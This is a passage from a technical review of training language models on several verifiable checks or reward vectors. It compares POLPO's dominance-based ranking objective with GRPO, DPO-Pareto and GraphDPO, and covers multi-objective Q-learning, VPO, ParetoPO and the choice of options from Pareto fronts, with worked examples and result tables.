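For programs A, B and C from the opening example, the tests establish only that A is better than C. Three of the six possible rankings agree with that, and they differ only in where they put B. Suppose the weights are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
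| B, A, C | 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 |

The total is A's share of the combined weight of A and C. This is true for any weights:

$$\Pr(A \text{ before } C) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_C}}.$$

B's score no longer appears, leaving the DPO probability for A against C. The objective does not push B's score up or down, but B's probability can still change because the probabilities of all responses depend on the same model parameters.

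Ranking models for partial orders predate this work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, fitted them by randomly sampling full rankings that agree with the known comparisons. POLPO computes the total exactly. Sixteen responses have about 21 trillion rankings, but many of these share the same set of responses still waiting for a place, and there are only 65,536 such sets. If $H(R)$ is the probability of ranking the set $R$ without contradicting a comparison, then

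$$H(R) = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\, H(R \setminus \{i\}), \qquad H(\varnothing) = 1,$$

where $i$ runs over the responses that nothing left in $R$ dominates. The denominator has to include every response in $R$. If it included only the permitted choices, the result would always be 1 and the model would learn nothing. In the coding experiments this calculation added less than 0.1% to training time.

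### One joint event or many separate pairs

Yamashita and colleagues compared POLPO with two simpler ways to train on the same wins. One, *DPO-Pareto*, applies the DPO loss to every dominance pair separately and averages the results. The other is GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed in *Beyond Pairs* for groups of ranked responses. For each response that beats at least one other, GraphDPO raises the probability of choosing it from a set containing itself and everything it beats.

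These objectives differ because comparisons that share a response are not independent. Suppose a group contains one correct program and two wrong ones, all with equal scores. The correct program comes first with probability 1/3, which is the value POLPO and GraphDPO use. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities, as DPO-Pareto in effect does, gives 1/4. With two correct programs and one wrong one, the wrong program comes last with probability 1/3, but GraphDPO now also gives 1/4 because it treats each correct program separately. GraphDPO and POLPO differed by more than a constant factor in about 80% to 90% of the coding groups that had a dominance pair, mostly because several responses with the same results beat the same other responses.

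At the start of training all scores are equal, so we can work out the first update by hand. A positive number in the table means the update makes that program more likely, and a negative number means less likely. Each column has its own scale, so only signs and proportions can be compared across columns.

| Group | Program | GRPO, pass-rate | DPO-Pareto | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | +1.41 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
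| | B | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| | C | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A, B, C and a correct program | Correct | +1.51 | +0.38 | +0.75 |
| | A | +0.30 | 0 | +0.25 |
| | B | −0.90 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| | C | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

When the group has no correct program, POLPO neither rewards nor penalises B, while the pass-rate reward makes B less likely. When the group includes a correct program, POLPO penalises B less than C, because B loses only to the correct program. But POLPO also makes A more likely in both groups, even though A only returns False. Learning only from clear wins removes the unsupported comparisons, but it can still reward a dead-end program that happens to dominate another.

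### The FizzBuzz experiment

Yamashita and colleagues tested POLPO in the controlled experiment where a policy trained on pass rate passed 98% of checks but almost never handled the input 33. Each program has three branches, and for each branch the policy picks a divisor and one of three outputs. With divisors from 2 to 60, there are about 5.5 million possible programs, two of which are correct. The policy generated 64 groups of eight programs at every update, and each run ended after 512,000 programs. The policy is small enough that the researchers could calculate its exact probability of generating a correct program instead of estimating it from samples.

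The table shows how many of five runs, each with a different random seed, reached a 90% probability of complete success. One column covers runs that use POLPO's objective but rank programs by pass rate.

| Target divisors | Largest divisor allowed | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass-rate | POLPO objective, pass-rate order | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
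| 3 and 5 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

POLPO succeeded in every run and needed between 82,000 and 100,000 programs on average. A version that ranked only complete successes above everything else did no better than all-pass GRPO, so the new objective did not help on this task without a more informative order.

Two programs for the target 3 and 11 show how the pass rate misleads. The first checks for multiples of 3, then for multiples of 11, and its last branch is useless, so it fails only on 33. The second checks for 33, then for multiples of 3, and its last branch is also useless, so it fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55. The first program gets the higher pass-rate reward, 59 to 56, even though correcting it means changing two of its three branches, while correcting the second means changing only one. Neither program dominates the other,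 so POLPO doesn't push the policy towards the first at the expense of the second.

The task suits POLPO unusually well because the policy can't generalise from one program to another, the checks are exact, and rare inputs account for a disproportionate share of the difficulty.

### Results with language models

For the coding tests, Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on MBPP, the collection of short Python problems that supplied programs A, B and C. They used 374 problems for training and 500 for testing, and ran each method with three seeds. The table gives the percentage of test problems on which one program passed every test, with the standard deviation across seeds.

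| Update rule | Order or reward | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30.0 | 62.4 |
| GRPO | All-pass | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO | Pass-rate | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 |
| GRPO | Dominance | 40.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.4 |
| POLPO objective | All-pass | 39.9 ± 1.7 | 66.4 ± 0.7 |
| POLPO objective | Pass-rate | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| DPO-Pareto | Dominance | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
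| GraphDPO | Dominance | 41.3 ± 1.4 | 65.9 ± 1.0 |
| POLPO | Dominance | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 |

POLPO clearly leads for the smaller model. For the larger one, its lead of 0.5 points over the pass-rate order is well within the variation between seeds. Although POLPO aims at complete success, it gained more on the average share of tests passed, where the larger model reached 75.5% with POLPO and 71.9% with the runner-up.

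The other experiments used different models and data. IFM5 and MulDimIF test written constraints. On MathIF, a response succeeds only if it meets its constraints and gets the mathematics right. All figures are percentages of responses that succeeded completely.

| Benchmark and model | Seeds | Before training | All-pass | Pass-rate | GraphDPO | DPO-Pareto | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
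| APPS, introductory problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 1 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
| IFM5, Qwen3-4B | 3 | 27.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 61.3 ± 0.2 |
| MulDimIF, Qwen3-4B | 3 | 57.3 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |
| MathIF without thinking, Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 | – | – | 21.4 |
| MathIF with thinking, Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 33.8 |

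POLPO has the highest score in every row, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage, but many of the margins are small. On IFM5, it beats both GRPO rewards by more than four points but DPO-Pareto by only 0.3. On MulDimIF, its lead over the pass-rate reward is about one standard deviation. On MathIF, it leads DPO-Pareto by eight problems out of 420. On APPS, the next-best method was REINFORCE++, another scalar-reward method, whose all-pass version scored 24.3. POLPO's lead there is 16 problems in 1,000, from a single seed.

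A model trained on another coding set, AceCode, also with one seed, did slightly better than the GRPO models on outside benchmarks. It tied with all-pass GRPO on HumanEval and led by three of 164 problems on a version with extra tests.

The coding runs were also short, with batch sizes that imply 60 updates on MBPP, 76 on APPS and 84 on AceCode. In Li and colleagues' experiments, partial credit gave one model an early lead that vanished later in the 768 updates. POLPO's lead on code may therefore reflect faster learning rather than a better final model. The instruction-following runs were longer, at 325 to 400 steps. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

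### Which part of the method helps

Yamashita and colleagues conclude from the MBPP results that POLPO needs both the dominance order and the ranking objective. The table seems at first to support this, because replacing either one lowered the smaller model's score to GRPO's or below.

The learning rates complicate this conclusion. On MBPP, POLPO used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, chosen on held-out training problems. GRPO with dominance and POLPO with the all-pass order were not tuned separately. They used GRPO's rates, which were 2.5 times lower for the smaller model and five times lower for the larger one. POLPO with the pass-rate order is a better comparison because it used the same rate as POLPO, although that rate had been chosen for POLPO.

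We can probably learn little about the ranking objective by comparing GRPO with dominance to POLPO. The GRPO version used the coefficients POLPO has when all scores are equal, as in the earlier table of first updates. POLPO recalculates them as the scores change, but with $\beta = 0.001$ the scores change very little. A response has to become $e^{100}$ times as likely relative to the reference model before its score rises by 0.1. So both methods probably used similar coefficients for most of training. They still differed in learning rate, and GRPO also clips its updates and divides each response's contribution by its length.

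All the IFM5 and MulDimIF runs used the same learning rate, and DPO-Pareto nearly matched POLPO on IFM5. Learning from dominance therefore seems to matter more for written constraints than treating the comparisons as one joint event. But each method that learned from dominance also replaced GRPO's update with DPO-style scores, and nobody ran the pass-rate order with those scores on these datasets. The gain of about four points over GRPO could come from either change.

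The IFM5 results by number of constraints give some evidence that both the way responses are ranked and something else contributed to POLPO's gains. On prompts with one constraint, the pass rate and dominance rank responses identically, yet POLPO scored 92.1 against 90.1 for pass-rate GRPO. Something other than the ranking may have helped, although what a model learns from longer prompts can also carry over to short ones. On prompts with three constraints the gap was wider, 54.9 against 48.7, as one would expect if the ranking also matters.

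In the tool-calling test, Xu and colleagues replaced dominance pairs with an order based on the summed reward and kept the loss the same. Accuracy fell, which is clearer evidence about the effect of the order. They also tried a stricter rule, which counted a win only if a response was better on every reward, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.5%. This rule discards useful pairs in which one response is better on one reward and equal on the other. It would be nearly useless with pass/fail checks, because a response could win only if it passed every check and the other response failed them all.

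*Beyond Pairs* is evidence for a group-based loss more than for dominance. Its version of GraphDPO scored 72.9 on APPS, compared with 68.7 for GRPO, but it changed the loss and still ranked programs by the share of tests they passed. Programs with the same pass rate went into the same level even if they passed different tests, and a program with a higher pass rate beat every program in the levels below it.

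### When no response wins

A group without a dominance pair contributes nothing to POLPO's update, even if every response in it fails something. In the rollout counts from the previous section, this was rare among groups with differing results. It could become common on tasks where attempts succeed in unrelated ways, such as writing a program with many independent features. Yamashita and colleagues suggest looking for sampling strategies that produce clear wins more often.

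More sampling can't help if the requirements conflict. POLPO relies on it being possible for a response to pass all of them. Where no such response exists, as in Agnihotri's artificial task, learning only from comparisons that one response clearly wins leaves the choice of compromise to chance or side effects of the training data.

### How the designer divides the checks

Dominance depends on what counts as one check. Suppose a prompt asks for a keyword and for three paragraphs of under 100 words each. Reply X has the keyword but is a single long paragraph. Reply Y lacks the keyword and has three paragraphs, all too long. If the format is one check, X passes the keyword check and Y passes none, so X dominates. If the number of paragraphs and their length are separate checks, Y passes the check on the number of paragraphs, which X fails, so neither reply dominates.

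Splitting a check into parts that must all hold can turn a win into an incomparable pair, or a tie into a win. It can never reverse a win, because the loser still fails some part of a check that the winner passes in full. Merging checks has the opposite effect. If all of them are merged, a response wins only when it passes every check and the other response doesn't. A designer who uses POLPO doesn't choose weights but still chooses how finely to divide the task into checks. The experiments don't test how much that choice matters.

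Repeating a check, however, does not affect dominance. Ten tests that always agree have the same effect as one, whereas the pass-rate reward counts all ten. In the FizzBuzz task, the program that fails only on 33 passes three more checks than the other because the range contains four numbers divisible by 11 but not by 3, and only one divisible by both. With one check for each kind of number, the two programs would have equal pass rates. Under dominance, they are incomparable in both cases.

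Unreliable checks do more damage. Suppose one response dominates another, and the designer adds ten checks that each response passes or fails at random with even odds. The better response does at least as well on each check with probability 3/4, so it still dominates only about 6% of the time. Random checks also create false wins between responses whose other results are identical.

### Trivial and vital checks

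Under dominance, a response that avoids a forbidden comma beats an otherwise identical one just as surely as a correct answer beats a wrong one. POLPO ignores how many checks separate two responses and which checks they are. If most of the wins in a group concern a trivial check, so does most of the update. The tool-calling tests by Xu and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning, so a response could similarly dominate another just by reasoning for longer, as long as it did no worse on the other rewards.

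Results on MathIF are mixed on how serious this is. With thinking disabled, the model trained with POLPO solved 26.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 31.4% for all-pass training. Its joint score was still higher because it met every formatting constraint on 81.4% of problems, compared with 55.7%. With thinking enabled, it did better on both the mathematics and the constraints, and solved 40.2% of the problems, compared with 27.1%.

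A designer who knows that one check matters more than the others can change the order without changing the algorithm, since the objective works with any strict partial order. For example, every correct answer could rank above every wrong one, and dominance on the formatting constraints could decide only between equally correct answers. The designer then has to judge that correctness matters more than formatting, but doesn't have to rank the formatting constraints against each other.

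### One score for every response

POLPO's training target leaves some pairs unranked, but its scores are ordinary numbers, so any two of them have an order. Comparisons with the rest of the group also affect unranked pairs indirectly. In the group with a correct program, the first update raises program A and lowers program B, although neither ranks above the other on the tests. If the fourth program instead crashes on every test, the update raises both, A by 0.64 and B by 0.36. A policy has to assign some probability to each program, so in practice it can't avoid favouring one of them, but POLPO doesn't make that preference part of the training goal.

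*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* represents incomparability in the learned reward as well. An expert may label two trajectories incomparable, and the method infers a reward with several dimensions, under which neither trajectory has to rank above the other. Learning is harder with several objectives because no model that meets the paper's requirements has a loss that is convex in the difference in utility, so training can settle on a suboptimal fit. The paper's bound on the error in the learned comparisons therefore includes a term that doesn't vanish.

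## Training on a vector of rewards

POLPO uses the verdict vector to decide which response wins, then learns a single score for each response. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the components separate for longer. At each step the environment returns a *vector-valued reward*, with one number per objective. The agent estimates the total reward it expects to collect on each objective, which gives a vector of values. A *utility function* turns this vector into one number when someone has to choose. The designer can supply that function before training or let the user supply it afterwards.

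### Utility of averages, or average utility

Write $G$ for the vector of returns from one episode and $f$ for the utility function. The agent can average over episodes first and then apply $f$, or apply $f$ to each episode and then average:

$$f(\mathbb{E}[G]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(G)]$$

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. They agree if $f$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can favour different policies. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a commuter and a patient. The commuter wants to spend less time travelling overall and can put up with a rare slow day, so the average matters. The patient has only one outcome, so that outcome has to strike the right balance between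 cure and side effects.

For lists of constraints, averaging each constraint's results before combining them can lose the most important information, which is whether the same response meets every constraint. In the two-lottery test, one policy meets both constraints half the time and the other never does, but both have average pass rates of (0.5, 0.5), so any function of those averages scores them equally. If the utility is instead the lower of the two results in each response, the first policy averages 0.5 and the second 0.

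One remedy, as before, is to add a component for joint success. But ten constraints have 1,023 combinations, so the designer has to choose which ones get a component. Alternatively, the learner can store complete verdict vectors, or estimate the full distribution of returns instead of only their average.

If the designer already knows $f$ and wants it applied to each complete response, a scalar reward can express the same goal. Keeping the vector may still help if priorities could change after training, or if the separate components make learning easier.

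### How the algorithms work

Ding and colleagues used a small game called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The agent picks a route for each leg. The table gives the ship's chance of surviving the leg and the average time the leg takes.

| Leg | Indirect | Direct | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100%, 12 | 90%, 5.5 | 85%, 0 |
| B to A | 100%, 10 | 90%, 7.9 | 85%, 0 |

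At least 88% of missions must succeed, and among policies that achieve this, the fastest is best.

*Q-learning* estimates the future return from each action in each state. The multi-objective version stores a vector $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. After the agent takes action $a$, receives the reward vector $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the basic update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,].$$

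Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a^*$ is the action that the utility function prefers in $s'$. The utility function affects only this choice of action. Suppose the current estimate for flying direct from A is (0.70, −12), where the first number is the chance of success and the second is minus the time. The ship flies direct and reaches B after 6 units of time, so the reward is (0, −6). At B, flying direct has an estimate of (0.9, −7.9). It meets the 88% requirement and is faster than the indirect route, so it is $a^*$. With no discounting, the new target is (0, −6) + (0.9, −7.9) = (0.9, −13.9). With a learning rate of 0.1, each component moves a tenth of the way to the target, to give a new estimate of (0.72, −12.19).

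If nobody knows the utility function yet, an algorithm can learn a *set of policies* that contains a best choice for every user it is meant to serve. Space Traders has nine policies that always choose the same route on each leg. Four of them are dominated, which leaves five:

| A to B | B to A | Missions that succeed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
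| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Teleport | 76.5% | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 |

A user who needs 88% would pick the second policy, and one who needs 80% would pick the third. An agent with such a set can switch policies as soon as its priorities change, which is the advantage Vamplew and colleagues claimed for vector rewards.

Another approach trains one policy that takes the weights as part of its input. During training, the designer draws random weights and rewards the policy with the matching weighted sum. The user later enters the weights they want. This avoids training a separate policy for each weighting, but, as with other uses of weighted sums, there can be useful policies that no weights select. In Space Traders, suppose a successful mission is worth $\lambda$ units of time. The second policy in the table beats the third only if $\lambda$ is at least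 120, and beats the first only if $\lambda$ is at most 75. No weights select it, although it is the best fixed policy for a user who needs 88% success. If the agent may randomise, using the third policy on 80% of missions and the first on 20% does better still, with 88% success and an average time of 11.2.

An agent can reach such policies with a nonlinear utility function, but it needs to know what it has already collected. If the utility is the smaller of its gold and diamond totals, an agent with three gold pieces and no diamonds should look for diamonds, while one in the same place with three diamonds and no gold should look for gold. Algorithms therefore make the *accumulated reward* part of the state, which multiplies the number of states the agent has to learn about.

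### Why learned values can mislead in random environments

Even with the accumulated reward in the state, Q-learning usually fails on Space Traders. The right choice at B depends on how the ship got there. After the direct route, which loses one ship in ten, the return leg has to be safe, but after the indirect route a 90% chance of success is enough. Every ship that reaches B has a success reward of zero so far, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart. It always chooses the direct route back, because that route's 90% success rate passes the 88% threshold. The indirect route is then the only first leg from A that keeps overall success above the threshold. The resulting policy takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

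Some of the same researchers had identified this problem in an earlier study. Ding and colleagues confirmed it and tried three remedies, running each method 20 times. The table shows how many runs ended with the best policy. A decreasing learning rate stabilizes the estimates.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Decreasing learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
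| Reward of −1 for losing the ship | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics about all episodes added | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

None of the remedies works in general. When the direct route had an extra stop, the penalty for losing the ship never produced the best policy in 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, the method with added statistics kept producing the policy that had been best before the swap. Committing to a whole policy avoids the problem at B, but even three actions in ten states give 59,049 policies to choose from.

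The constant-rate results show a separate problem with noise. A small error in ordinary Q-learning leads the agent to an action that is nearly as good, but with a threshold it can lead to a completely different outcome. Flying direct both ways succeeds only 81% of the time, but in one run a lucky streak lifted its estimate above 88%, and the agent temporarily treated it as the best policy.

Ding and colleagues suggested that later work could learn the distribution of returns or use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy instead of choosing actions state by state. They warned that these methods usually produce randomised policies, which are unacceptable in some applications. The language-model experiments of 2026 build on GRPO, a policy-gradient method. They score complete responses, so they don't depend on value estimates at each step, but they raise the question of what the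 vector of rewards adds.

### Varied answers for a later search

Many systems ask a language model for a large number of answers and keep the best. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, argue that training on a scalar reward is bad preparation for this, because the model's answers become too similar. Their method, VPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes three answers to a prompt, one after another, in a single response.
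2. Each answer gets a reward vector, such as its result on every test.
3. The algorithm draws 100 random sets of weights, uniformly from all those that add up to 1.
4. For each set of weights, it takes the highest weighted sum among the three answers.
5. The average of these maxima is the reward for the whole response, and GRPO does the rest.

In symbols, a set of answers $S$ earns

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S}\, w \cdot r(y)\Big].$$

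With sets of two programs instead of three, A and B from the opening example earn 0.75 together, A and C earn 0.67, and B and C earn 0.5. Adding B to A raises the reward because B scores higher than A when the third test has most of the weight, but adding C doesn't, because A passes every test that C passes. The pass-rate reward gives B and C the same credit.

The reward also depends on whether the same answer meets multiple constraints. A pair of answers with results (1, 1) and (0, 0) earns 1, whereas a pair with (1, 0) and (0, 1) earns 0.75, even though the average pass rates are the same.

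Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that the best set, if it can hold enough responses, includes every response that is the unique best under some weights. Responses that no weights select, like the one-paragraph summary discussed earlier, are never needed. If one response can pass every check, it scores highest under all weights, and the other responses in the set add nothing. So for most programming tasks, variety in the set can only help in reaching a correct solution.

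VPO was tested on four tasks. In Maze, a route can collect gold or diamonds, but the step limit prevents it from collecting everything. MuSiQue questions require evidence from several paragraphs, EUREQA requires the model to identify five linked entities, and ToolRL tests function calls. The table gives the expected best score among 3 answers and among 30, using the same fixed weights that GRPO trained on. *Max@k* is a scalar method that trains directly for the best of several independent answers.

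| Task | Before training | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.341 / 0.714 | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.512 / 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 0.310 / 0.423 | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.742 / 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.213 / 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.112 / 0.123 | 0.921 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.954 | 0.897 / 0.952 |

With 30 answers, VPO beats GRPO on every task. GRPO's answers also vary less. On MuSiQue, its 30 answers contained only 1.33 different reward vectors on average, compared with 3.33 for VPO. In separate runs on MuSiQue, GRPO still scored lower than VPO when trained with three times as many responses per prompt (0.763 against 0.779 on the best of three).

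But VPO's advantage is much smaller against Max@k, which is a better scalar for this goal. With 30 answers, VPO leads Max@k by 0.016 to 0.042 on three tasks and trails it by 0.002 on ToolRL. With three answers, VPO trails on every task except EUREQA. Each method had only one training run per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On Maze, the untrained model beat all the trained ones when it had 30 attempts.

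The experiments also don't isolate what the random weights contribute. Using random weights in GRPO, with one answer at a time, made almost no difference on MuSiQue. Generating three answers and adding up their fixed-weight scores did worse than VPO on all four tasks. But no run used fixed weights to reward the best of three answers, which would have differed from VPO only in the weights.

VPO is a poor choice for a system that uses the first answer it gets. In another pair of runs on MuSiQue, single answers averaged 0.663 under VPO and 0.735 under GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO was also better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then took 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts and let each model improve its programs over 200 rounds of search. The VPO model kept solving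 new problems, while the GRPO model levelled off early.

The method also needs objectives that aren't strongly correlated. On UltraFeedback, where a reward model scores general answers on five qualities, the five scores had an average correlation of 0.95 in VPO's answers. With one answer, VPO scored 0.700, no better than the untrained model, while GRPO scored 0.741. With about 50 answers, VPO scored 0.776 and GRPO scored 0.779.

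### Models that accept weights, and merged models

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained a weight-conditioned model on Maze by adding the weights to the prompt in words and numbers. After training, its best score among three answers was 0.205, below the untrained model's 0.341, and the score was the same whether the prompt contained the fixed weights or random ones. The model gave one kind of answer regardless of the weights. On UltraFeedback, a weight-conditioned model did learn, but it scored 0.727 with one answer, compared with 0.741 for ordinary GRPO.

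Both runs used the same simple recipe, in which each training prompt kept a single set of weights throughout, so they don't rule out better ways of conditioning. But at any given weighting, even a perfect weight-conditioned model can only match the best model trained for that weighting alone. Its benefit is that the weighting can be chosen after training.

*Merging*, the method behind DPO soups, offers a similar choice with less compute, because the user can average the single-objective models in any proportion. As described earlier, it did poorly when most of the training pairs conflicted. Averaging the models' parameters also doesn't guarantee the straight line of compromises that randomising between the models does.

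### Accuracy against tool use

In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer correctly with few calls to a tool, either a Python interpreter or a search engine. The reward vector contains correctness and an efficiency score. The efficiency score is 1 if the model matches the fewest calls used in any successful attempt so far, about 0.5 for one more call and 0.25 for two more.

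Li and colleagues' method, ParetoPO, has two stages. The first trains on a weighted sum, with 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on efficiency, multiplied by a factor that grows when the model reaches new trade-offs on validation data. They call this dynamic weighting, but the factor multiplies the whole sum, so the ratio of the weights stays fixed. In the published algorithm, all responses in a training step also share the same factor, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it almost completely.

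The second stage sorts each group of responses into ranks. Responses that nothing dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 responses dominate get rank 2, and so on. A better rank always means a higher advantage, and the weighted sum makes smaller adjustments within a rank. Suppose one answer is correct and uses the minimum number of calls, a second is correct but uses one extra call, and a third is wrong and uses the minimum. Their reward vectors are (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first dominates the other two, which share rank 2, and the published formula gives advantages of 2, 1.25 and 0.75. The second and third get different advantages only because of the weighted sum, since neither dominates the other.

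The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tool calls. OTC-GRPO and MO-GRPO are scalar methods that also reward efficiency.

| Task and model size | Accuracy only | OTC-GRPO | MO-GRPO | ParetoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5 billion | 77.8 / 2.1 | 74.0 / 1.3 | 71.2 / 2.0 | 80.0 / 0.9 |
| MATH500, 7 billion | 82.2 / 2.2 | 81.0 / 1.5 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 84.6 / 1.2 |
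| Natural Questions, 3 billion | 40.4 / 1.4 | 44.4 / 1.0 | 41.2 / 1.8 | 48.0 / 0.9 |
| Natural Questions, 7 billion | 39.9 / 1.7 | 44.4 / 1.0 | 41.5 / 1.4 | 50.1 / 0.9 |

ParetoPO is better on both objectives in every row, even compared with training for accuracy alone. The accuracy-only models therefore still had room to improve, and it was possible to use fewer tools without giving up correct answers. Li and colleagues suggest that redundant tool calls add noise and make it harder to learn which steps helped.

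This makes the results less informative about trade-offs. The closest test of the vector part replaced Pareto ranking with GRPO's usual advantages. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.0% on MATH500 for the smaller model and from 48.0% to 46.9% on Natural Questions. Without the ranking, the model still beat OTC-GRPO by 3.0 and 2.5 points, so at least half of the lead came from something other than the ranking, possibly from training settings, since ParetoPO used techniques from DAPO while the baselines ran on their original code.

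ParetoPO's results still depended heavily on the weights. With 0.2 on correctness and 0.8 on efficiency, accuracy on MATH500 was only 71.5%, with 0.6 tool calls per problem. Li and colleagues tried five weightings for their own method but report no similar search for the scalar baselines, so it is unclear whether a well-tuned scalar would have matched it. Low tool use is also weak evidence of a good compromise between accuracy and efficiency. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* found that all the methods in its 2026 experiments cut tool calls quickly, and that the baselines sometimes lost accuracy in the process.

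### Choosing from the front

Covering all the compromises takes many more combinations of weights as objectives are added. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Dominance also eliminates fewer options. If 100 options have independent random scores, about 5 of them are non-dominated with two objectives, 44 with five and 94 with ten. With ten objectives, a method like ParetoPO would put nearly every response in the first rank, and the weights would determine the order.

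Someone still has to pick one option. *MOAE* (2026), a search method for AI agents, keeps non-dominated candidates within a limited budget per query and applies the user's preference only at deployment. This lets people see what is achievable before they commit, which is better than guessing weights in advance. It works only if the option they prefer is still among the candidates.

Özer and Wolfert (2026) show in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* that the option with the highest combined preference may not be on a Pareto front. They constructed six design problems, each with two measurements and one or two decision-makers. For each problem they computed four Pareto fronts, one for each way of treating the two measurements as "more is better" or "less is better". In three of the six problems, the option with the highest combined preference was on none of the four fronts.

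The failures occur when a preference peaks in the middle. Suppose a user wants a summary of about 200 words at the lowest possible price, and every length is available at every price. The front contains only the shortest summary if shorter counts as better, or only the longest if longer does, so it never includes the 200-word one. Two people with opposite preferences can cause the same problem even if neither has a target. In one of the constructed problems, the first person wants more of something but values each addition less than the last, while the second minds each addition more than the last, so their combined preference is highest in between.

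Özer and Wolfert chose these problems to test whether the preferred option always survives, so three out of six is not an estimate of how often it gets lost in practice. They conclude that preferences should be taken into account before any filtering by dominance. A smaller change also works for their examples, in which the combined preference is a weighted sum of each person's satisfaction with each measurement. Computing the front from those satisfactions instead of the raw measurements always keeps the preferred option, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. For the summary, this means scoring closeness to 200 words instead of length. A pass/fail check for 180 to 220 words works similarly, since passing is always better than failing.
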